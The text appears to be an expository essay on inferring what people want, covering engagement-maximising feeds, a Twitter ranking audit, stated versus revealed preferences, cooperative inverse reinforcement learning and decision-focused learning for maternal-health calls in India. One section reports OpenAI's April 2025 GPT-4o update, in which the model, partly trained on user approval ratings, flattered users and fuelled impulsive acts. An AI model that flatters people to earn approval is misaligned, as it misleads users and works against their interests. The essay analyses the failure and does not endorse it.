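Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something worth $W$. A visit therefore has two phases. She first sees items that interest her, $1/(1-q)$ of them on average, and gains $v-W$ from each. When her interest ends, she stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps moving on, which is another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and loses $W$ on each:

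$$\text{items seen} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't visit if the net utility would be negative. The table shows some results for $v=3$ and $W=1$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Span $q$ | Items seen | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
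| 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 29 |

If a platform raises moreishness from 0.5 to 0.9, the user's visits more than double in length, but she loses nearly all the benefit of visiting. If it raises moreishness slightly further, she quits. A platform that measures success by time spent would take her for its keenest user and have no warning that she was about to leave. Visits are the same length in the third and last rows, so length alone can't show whether she got a utility of 1 or 29.

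Some moreishness can be good for the user. Suppose that moreish items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that $v$ rises steadily from 3 to 4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, with $q$ still at 0.8. The user is then best off at a moreishness of 0.55, where her utility is 11.5, compared with 10 when nothing is moreish. Visits are longest at 0.94, where she sees about 20 items and gains nothing from the visit.

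Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises time spent is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can arise even if the user has no impulsive self. For a user who wants to mend a tap, two good videos worth 3 each give a net utility of 4, while five rambling ones worth 1.5 each give 2.5 and keep her more than twice as long. But when nothing is very moreish and all the content is about equally valuable, maximising time spent is nearly as good for the user as maximising her utility.

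To find out which situation it is in, a platform can survey people after their visits. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to decide how far to trust the clicks. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. A platform could also ask people how much of their time on it they regret, but it shouldn't simply minimise reported regret, since people who never visit have none. Reminders to take a break may help more. In the third row of the table, replacing a tenth of the items with reminders that have no value or appeal and don't end her interest would shorten the visit from 14 items to about 10 and raise her utility from 1 to about 5.

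How often people come back is a limited measure of how much they benefit. In the model, a user visits whenever she expects any benefit, so she returns for a utility of 1 just as she would for 10.

The model is theoretical, and it counts only the reflective self's utility as the user's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and people who think the woman with the alarm really wants to sleep would reject it in her case. It is easier to accept for someone who wishes she had stopped scrolling an hour ago.

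### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what those people said they wanted to see (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). It was difficult to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own decisions, because someone who sees angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry people.

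The researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online platform for paid tasks. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second set reflects the person's choices about whom to follow, without the algorithm's ranking. Each participant then answered questions about all of the roughly twenty tweets, in random order.

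Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The table shows how the tweets it selected differed from those in the chronological feed. Each difference is in standard deviations of that measure in the chronological feed. The "out-group" is the other political side.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
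| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about her own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

So the algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people tweets they said they wanted, but did worse on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the platform. Together, these results are what the model of two selves would predict for moreish political content. They don't prove that the model is right, because people may also tell a survey that they want less angry politics than they really do. But the readers also reported feeling angrier after the algorithm's tweets, which is harder to explain in this way.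 (They reported feeling slightly happier too.)

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's.

But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, with about as much towards the other side as before. It did not significantly improve readers' feelings about their opponents compared with the algorithm's feed. People who rate tweets for themselves apparently don't much mind attacks on the other side, and a feed that follows their ratings could leave them hearing less from that side.

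Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to an out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. But the researchers chose the rule against hostility themselves rather than deriving it from readers' ratings, so it is closer to the kind of standard Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to agree on.

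The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. A 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political polarisation after up to three months.

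### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Language models can also learn from their users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

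OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made the flattery worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

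Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. With any one of the new signals added, the candid answer still scores 0.6 points higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. This is over-optimisation again, except that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings accurately recorded what users approved of at the time. OpenAI hasn't said how much each change contributed, so the incident is weaker evidence against using the ratings than against relying on approval to decide whether a model is ready.

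OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. A trial of this kind could hardly have caught the problem, because if people like being flattered, a model that flatters them will do well both in training on their approval and in a test of their approval.

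OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but it won't help if they keep enjoying advice that is bad for them.

The changes to testing address that problem more directly. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to the opinions of expert testers. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good. To do this, it has to judge answers against its written description of how its models should behave. That description already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out.

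## Is it better to watch people, ask them or let them teach?

Written instructions often leave out something that matters. A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a very long layover because she didn't think to rule one out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, start from this example and ask whether an agent learns more about someone from her instructions or from her past choices. Either answer was plausible beforehand. Instructions can be as precise as the writer likes, whereas a few choices always fit many sets of preferences. But people may not know how to describe what they want.

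### Prompts against choices

Ellis and Huang asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each participant then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for her, and she could look back at her choices as she wrote. Later she made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Ellis and Huang gave her first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and her prompt to another, then counted how many of her new choices each copy predicted correctly. Her bonus depended on one decision picked at random, either her own or an agent's, so she had a reason to choose carefully and write a useful prompt.

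| What the agent received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between her prompt and her choices is small but statistically significant. The first row shows what the agent could predict about anyone. Her choices added 9 points to that and her prompt added 6, which makes the gap look larger. The language model's use of the choices was unremarkable, since a standard economic model of risk aversion with the logit rule, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75%.

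Two informative choices were enough for the agent to do as well as it did with the prompt. It reached only 68% with two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

The third row of the table shows that prompts Claude wrote, under the same instructions as the participants, predicted about as well as the choices did. A written prompt can therefore hold most of the useful information in 13 choices, but the participants' prompts didn't. Theirs averaged 239 characters against Claude's 1,546, and used words like "highest" and "chance" where Claude's used "expected" and "value". Models also differ in how well they write these prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote were no better than people's, although it predicted 74% of choices from Claude's prompts.

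Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Some of this variation must be luck, since one extra correct guess out of 13 raises a person's score by almost 8 points. But choices tended to have a larger advantage among people who violated expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility of each prize by its probability. For example, someone might prefer a certain 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 40, but prefer a 20% chance of 40 to a 25% chance of 30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory requires the same choice in both. Among people with no violations, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional violation was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the prompt and 2.6 for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who violate the theory have more complicated preferences,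 which are harder to put into words.

Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which isn't significantly different from chance. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate, and they greatly overestimated the difference between the agents. Someone who knew which method suited her would still sometimes, by chance, pick the agent that did worse over 13 questions, so the 56% probably understates what people know about themselves.

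I would not carry the result far beyond lotteries.

Prizes and probabilities describe a lottery completely, and the new choices closely resembled the old ones. By contrast, a traveller's last few bookings may not show how she feels about spending a night in an airport, though she could tell us in one sentence. But flights differ in so many ways that it is also harder to write down everything relevant.

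The scoring also treats whatever a person chose as correct, so an agent could score well by switching off the alarm of the woman who meant to run. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that temptation, or the wish to look good, can make it unclear which preferences are true. Giving an agent both the prompt and the choices doesn't resolve this, because the model then decides which to follow. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49%.

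### Stated priorities and ratings

AI assistants often invite users to describe the answers they want, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "creative". In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well such descriptions match the answers people rate highly. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and helpfulness, and then each held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the first message in each conversation, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 29,347 of these rated answers, from 21 models.

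The scores depended heavily on features the survey did not mention. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, with other measured features equal. Lists and headings also raised the score, and refusal language lowered it.

Whether people's priorities matched their scores depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the attributes. They first used features of the text; for factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words. People who gave an attribute higher priority put hardly any more weight on the matching feature, and the average effect of 0.09 points could easily be zero. Chen and colleagues then used other participants' perceptions, such as how factual they had found each model's answers. People who gave an attribute higher priority favoured the models that others found strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, and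 it vanished when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

Most of the text features were poor measures of what readers perceive. Readers found longer answers more factual, but the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed to them. An analyst who had only the text features might have concluded that people don't know what they want, even though much of the problem was with the features. The second measure is also flawed, because it describes a model's general reputation instead of the specific answer, and models with a good reputation for one attribute tended to have a good reputation for all of them.

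People's written comments predicted how much weight they gave length better than their stated priorities did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information. This is probably because a comment names the feature. Rating helpfulness at 90 out of 100 doesn't show whether 100 words or 300 would be more helpful, but "too long" does, and the person writes it after seeing such an answer. The evidence covers only length, and the automatic coding found only about a fifth of the requests.

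None of this personal information improved prediction much. A model fitted to everyone ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's written feedback raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. People differ consistently in how much they like long answers, but six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost uncorrelated.

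Two choices were much more informative in the lottery experiment because lotteries differ in only a few ways and the researchers had picked revealing pairs. Two answers to a message can differ in length, tone, content and much else at once. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up to PRISM that had a similar result. It brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that fine-tuning a model on one person's preferences worked only marginally better than using everyone's.

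### What people say they would pay

Economists estimating the value of a park or a planned railway often have no purchases to study, so they ask people to choose between hypothetical options. The estimates can differ from those that real choices would give, an error called hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier meta-analyses found this bias distorts estimates of what people would pay by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13.

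Haghani and colleagues reviewed nearly 60 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Experiments on health often found negligible bias, those on consumer goods and transport usually found a lot, and those on the environment had mixed results. Many studies found bias in how much people would pay in total, or in whether they would buy at all, but not in how they traded one attribute against another. A survey might therefore overstate how many people will buy an electric car but still correctly measure how much range they would give up for a lower price.

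Survey answers about moral goods seem especially prone to bias. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher for themselves. The experimenters thought this was because people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and in a survey they can do so without paying anything.

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, report that researchers can reduce the bias by warning people about it beforehand, convincing them that their answers will have consequences, and asking afterwards how certain they are. They also found that offering a choice between options helps. But Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that indirect methods of this kind overstate what people will pay by more than direct questions do, so offering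 a choice is not enough on its own to prevent the bias.

Studies of toll roads have found the opposite bias. Small, Winston and Yan (2005), in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, studied a motorway near Los Angeles where drivers can pay to use uncongested express lanes. Real choices implied a median value of time of $21.46 an hour, while hypothetical choices implied $11.92. Brownstone and Small (2004), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, report a wider gap on a second Californian road, about $40 an hour from real choices and $16 from hypothetical ones.

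Brownstone and Small offer two possible explanations. Drivers may plan to take the free lanes but end up paying for the express lanes because they left home late, and then answer the survey according to their plans. Or they may misjudge the delay, since drivers on both roads thought the express lanes saved them about twice as much time as they did. A survey question about saving twenty minutes would then make them think of a delay that really lasts ten, and they would offer only what they would pay to avoid that delay. The survey's estimate of the value of their time would therefore be half what it should be.

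Brownstone and Small lean towards the real choices, because planners evaluate roads using actual travel times. Real choices are clearly the right basis for forecasting how many drivers will pay. But if drivers pay because they overestimate how much time they save, the higher figure exaggerates what each minute is worth to them.

### One model from both kinds of data

Real choices have a practical weakness. At rush hour the toll and the time saved rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them drivers are responding to. A survey can vary them independently. The simplest joint model gives both kinds of choice the same weights on minutes saved, $t$, and the toll, $m$, but different amounts of noise:

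$$\ln(\text{odds of paying}) = \frac{w_t\,t - w_m\,m}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ takes one value for real choices and another for survey answers. If the survey answers are twice as noisy, an analyst who ignored this would find weights half as large, but the value of a minute, $w_t/w_m$, would be the same. Some early environmental studies corrected for the difference in noise and found that real and hypothetical choices led to similar conclusions.

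The correction can't help when the ratio differs, as it did on the toll roads. Small and colleagues therefore let the average weights on time, toll and reliability differ between real choices and survey answers. They assumed only that people's tastes vary around those averages in a similar way in both, and that traits such as age and sex have the same effect. When they tried to measure how much drivers differ for unobserved reasons, the estimation failed to converge with real choices alone but converged once they added the survey answers. They found that drivers at the 75th percentile value their time at about 10 dollars an hour more than those at the 25th. The survey answers improved the estimate of how people vary without setting the average, which is a sensible way to use data that may be biased.

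### Letting people teach

The methods so far treat a person as someone to observe or question. If she knows that a robot is learning from her, she may do better to act differently. Making coffee efficiently, for example, doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has been left on the heat. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible rewards and updates them as it sees her act. Because the reward is hers, the robot aims to get coffee for her rather than for itself. Both gain when the robot learns what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it.

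In the worked example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If she simply did the task, she would make two of whichever she preferred, and one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples will estimate $\theta$ at 0.25 and make 90 staples. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more:

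| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. For any $\theta$, making one of each yields a total of 51 and making two paperclips yields $92\theta$, so she should make two paperclips only if $\theta$ is above 51/92, or about 0.55. By symmetry, she should make two staples only if it is below 41/92. In between, the best demonstration isn't the best way to do the task, and a robot that assumes it is will misread her. But averaged over every possible $\theta$, teaching raises the total by only about 0.3, from 69.

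Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid. A person who just did the task went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A person who was teaching also visited the other good areas, and the robot did significantly better after these demonstrations over 500 randomly drawn rewards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such games much faster to solve and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Teaching still emerged in the larger problems they solved.

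### When people don't teach as expected

Solving the game gives the best plan for two players who could agree on it beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming a person to follow such a plan is "clearly infeasible in reality". A robot therefore has to guess whether the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which wrong guess does more harm.

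In one example, a robot is allowed on the pavement and has to learn whether it is also allowed on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking home takes the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees a person on the pavement. If it assumes that she is just walking home, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes that she is teaching, it puts the chance at zero. Wrongly assuming that she is teaching can therefore make the robot certain of something false, while wrongly assuming that she is just walking home only leaves it less sure than it could have been.

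Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where the two share a payoff. Let $T$ and $D$ stand for a person who teaches and one who just does the task, and $t$ and $d$ for a robot that assumes one or the other. Then

$$U(T,t) \ge U(T,d) \ge U(D,d) \ge U(D,t).$$

A robot does best when it correctly assumes whether a person is teaching it or acting ordinarily. If it isn't expecting a lesson, it does at least as well with a teacher's actions as with ordinary ones. Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person.

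They then tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people in an earlier experiment. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see what they did. The robot that expected no teaching was at least as accurate with both groups, although its lead among those trying to teach wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulations, this mismatch cut the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%. That wasn't enough to explain its poor result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

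A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted the participants' moves far better, but a robot that used it inferred their rewards no better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer goals worse. In that example, the robot starts with the wrong probabilities for the goals, and the model that predicts less well happens to offset the error.

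One suggestion is to focus on making robots easier to teach, which may mean making them simpler. For example, a system can already act on a written request for a shorter answer without a theory of how people teach.

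## When should a learning method be tailored to the decision it serves?

Even with an exact specification of what someone wants, a system still has to predict which action will achieve it. In two-stage learning, also called predict-then-optimise, an analyst makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then picks the action that would be best if they were correct. In decision-focused learning, the analyst trains the predictive model on the quality of the decisions it leads to, and accepts less accurate predictions if the decisions improve.

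### A better fit and a worse route

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather, and it is the cheaper route once $x$ passes about 1. A least-squares line fits the past costs much better than a second line does, but it predicts that the switch happens at $x=4$. A driver who relies on it stays on the fixed-cost route when $x$ is between 1 and 4, where the other is cheaper. The second line puts the switch close to the right place, so it leads to nearly perfect decisions.

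For example, suppose a main road always takes 60 minutes. A mountain pass takes 132 minutes in snow (weather 0), 72 in sleet (weather 1) and 48 in anything better (weather 2 to 8). The nine kinds of weather are equally common.

| Minutes over the pass | Weather 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 132 | 72 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Least-squares line | 87 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 33 |
| Decision-focused line | 96 | 75 | 54 | 33 | −72 |

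The least-squares line is straight, so the slow trips in snow pull it too high in weather 2 and 3. A driver who follows it takes the main road on those days and loses 12 minutes each time. With the other line she never loses time, because it is always on the correct side of 60. But it is much less accurate as a forecast. Its root-mean-square error is 64 minutes, against 20 for the least-squares line, and in the best weather it predicts a travel time below minus 60 minutes. So an analyst should fit such a line only if nobody will use its predictions for anything but this choice.

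### Training on decisions

Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, $S$ the set of possible decisions, and $w^*(\hat c)$ the decision that would be best if the predictions were true. The decision loss is

$$\ell(\hat c,c) = c\cdot w^*(\hat c) - c\cdot w^*(c),$$

which is the true cost of the decision she makes minus the true cost of the best one. In weather 2, the least-squares line gives a loss of $60-48=12$.

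Most training methods improve a model by following the gradient of its loss, but in this example the gradient of the decision loss is zero everywhere except at one jump, where it doesn't exist. If the prediction for weather 2 falls from 74 minutes to 73, the driver still takes the main road and the loss is still 12. At 60 the loss drops to 0, and then it stays there. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, point out that this problem arises whenever the options are discrete or form a region with flat sides, which covers most routing and scheduling problems.

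Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed training on a substitute, the SPO+ loss (for "smart predict-then-optimise"):

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c) = \max_{w\in S}\{c\cdot w - 2\hat c\cdot w\} + 2\hat c\cdot w^*(c) - c\cdot w^*(c).$$

In weather 2, the SPO+ loss is the larger of $2\hat t-108$ and zero, where $\hat t$ is the predicted time over the pass. The loss is 40 at a prediction of 74 minutes, 12 at 60 and zero at 54, which is halfway between the main road's 60 minutes and the true 48. SPO+ is never smaller than the decision loss, so reducing it also limits the decision loss. It is also convex, and its slope is nonzero wherever the prediction is on the wrong side of the main road's 60 minutes. The decision-focused line in the table has an SPO+ loss of zero in every kind of weather.

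Focusing on the decision also changes which data are worth collecting. In Liu's example, observations with $x$ above 4 mostly improve the fit where the choice is already clear, while observations near 1 prevent mistakes. A large change in costs may also leave the decision unchanged. If the cost of the uncertain route rose by 5 whenever $x$ was below 1, standard measures of the distance between distributions would show a big shift, but the driver was already avoiding that route there.

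### When ordinary estimation learns faster

If the analyst fits a curve that can take the right shape, accurate predictions are enough to put the switch in the right place. Every trip helps determine the curve, including trips in fine weather. Wan and Liu report that Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao showed in 2022 that, in this case, plain least squares can approach the best decisions faster than decision-focused methods.

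Least squares does so well here because the driver's average loss shrinks faster than the prediction error. Suppose the predicted difference between the routes is off by at most 2 minutes. The driver chooses wrongly only on days when the true difference is under 2 minutes, and then she loses less than 2 minutes. If the differences vary smoothly from day to day, halving the error roughly halves the number of such days and halves the most she can lose on each, so her average loss falls to about a quarter. Decision-focused training can't use the data as fully. Liu explains that turning predictions into decisions filters out much of the information in them. For example, predictions of 20 and 59 minutes lead to the same route, so the decision loss is the same for both.

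If the model can't represent the true relationship, more data won't fix least squares. After a million trips, the straight line in the example would still cross 60 minutes at weather 4. Liu concludes that decision-focused training can do better in such cases. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023, 2025) and Lan and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to a wider range of optimisation problems and study how misspecification affects each method as data accumulate.

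Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so the theory doesn't settle which method to use. The choice depends on whether the wrong decisions come mainly from too little data or from a model with the wrong functional form. I would start with two-stage learning and compare its decision loss on held-out data with that of a more flexible model. If the flexible model does no better, tailoring may not help much.

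Computation is another cost. Most decision-focused methods have to solve the optimisation problem again at every training step. Wan and Liu avoid this by using two facts about linear problems. Doubling every predicted cost doesn't change the best decision, so only the direction of the cost vector matters. Doubling every true cost doubles the loss from a mistake, so days with large costs should count for more. Their loss is

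$$\ell_{\text{WISE}}(\hat c,c) = \lVert c\rVert\,\Big\lVert \hat c - \frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert}\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert c\rVert$ is the length of the cost vector. They report decisions about as good as those of leading methods, with training that is faster by orders of magnitude. However, the set of options $S$ appears nowhere in the formula. A day when two routes take 600 and 601 minutes gets about eleven times the weight of a day when they take 60 and 48, although much less depends on the choice. So the method is tailored to linear decisions in general, and not to any one of them.

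Sometimes the decision determines what to predict. When costs add up, as travel times do, predicting the average is enough. But a baker who loses 3 pounds for each loaf she runs short and 1 pound for each one left over should bake enough to meet demand on three days out of four. She can't work out how many loaves that is from even a perfect forecast of average demand. Liu uses this kind of stocking decision, known as the newsvendor problem, to show why linear problems are the easy case.

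### Learning only what affects value

In a sequence of decisions, the predictions are about where each action leads. When a planner calculates $Q$, she uses them only in the sum $\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$, the average value of the next state. Two models of the world that give the same sum therefore lead to the same plan. Suppose a driver can end up in either of two car parks, equally close to her office. A model that confuses them makes large errors in $p$ and none in $Q$. Value-aware model learning therefore penalises the error in the sum instead of the error in the probabilities:

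$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|.$$

MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, used a related idea. Its internal model learned to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reproduce the board or the screen.

Because $V$ depends on the reward, the model may stop being useful when the reward changes. If one car park starts charging, a model that doesn't distinguish between the car parks can't help the driver avoid it. She would have to learn a new model, whereas an ordinary model of where each road leads would still be correct.

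### Choosing whom to call

The largest field test of decision-focused learning involved phone calls in India. ARMMAN, a charity, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can phone them to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than the staff can call.

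Researchers model this as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each mother is an "arm" with two states, listening or not listening, and each week the planner chooses $K$ mothers to call. "Restless" means that a mother's state can change even if nobody calls her. Each week a mother listens is worth 1, and any other week is worth 0.

Finding the best plan for thousands of mothers together is intractable, so planners give each mother a score called the Whittle index and call those with the highest scores. The index is the smallest reward for not calling her that would make the planner indifferent between calling and not calling. Suppose a call raises the chance that a silent mother listens next week from 10% to 40%, a mother who is listening continues with probability 80% whether or not anyone calls, and the discount factor is 0.9. Her index is 0.73, so the call is worth about three quarters of a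 week of listening. For a mother whose chance rises from 50% to 80%, the call has the same immediate effect, but the index is 0.37 because she would probably have come back soon anyway.

The planner doesn't know these probabilities and has to predict them from things like a mother's age, education and stage of pregnancy. In Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, training works as follows:

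1. A model predicts four probabilities for each mother, one for each combination of state and action.
2. The computer works out her Whittle index. Once it knows which action is best in each state, the index is the solution to a set of linear equations, so it has a usable gradient.
3. A smooth rule gives mothers with higher indices a higher chance of a call. A strict cut-off at the top $K$ would bring back the problem of zero gradients.
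4. Past records supply an estimate of how much listening this rule would have produced, with more weight on records that resemble its choices.
5. The computer adjusts the model to raise that estimate, and returns to step 1.

Two-stage learning would stop after the first step and adjust the model to make the observed histories as likely as possible. On ARMMAN's past data, this gave more accurate predictions than decision-focused learning but worse choices of whom to call. With 126 calls over seven weeks in a group of 639 mothers, Wang and colleagues estimated that two-stage learning led to about 15 more messages heard than making no calls, which was no better than calling at random. Decision-focused learning led to about 50 more.

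### The trial with 9,000 mothers

Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, then tested both methods in the field. They randomly divided 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. One group received no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks, with the mothers selected using two-stage learning in one group and decision-focused learning in the other. The researchers followed all three groups for four more weeks.

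A mother counted as engaged in a week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Engagement drops were counted by subtracting her engagement in each later week from her engagement at the start, then adding up the differences. An "engagement drop" is therefore a lost week of listening, and one mother can account for several.

The group without calls had 1,765 drops. Decision-focused calls prevented 560 of these (31%) and two-stage calls prevented 181 (10%), a difference of 379. A later history of the project, *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), mistakenly describes the 560 as the number prevented beyond the two-stage group. The original paper measures both figures against the group without calls, and its regression result is consistent with this, with an estimated benefit of 0.19 weeks per mother, or about 570 weeks for 3,000 mothers.

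When each method is compared with no calls, the p-value is 0.024 for the decision-focused method and 0.48 for the two-stage method. Neither test compares the two methods directly, so these p-values don't show that one beat the other. They imply a standard error of about 0.085 weeks per mother, and the methods differ by about 0.13 weeks. A direct comparison would have a p-value of roughly 0.13, which is suggestive but weak evidence of a difference.

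Verma and colleagues compared the methods directly, using mothers' behavior in the two weeks before and after a call. After the call, mothers in the decision-focused group listened for 17 seconds more per message, and those in the two-stage group for 7 seconds more. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the methods picked different mothers. Someone who has just stopped listening may start again without a call, so a method that picks more such mothers will show a larger improvement even if its calls are no more effective.

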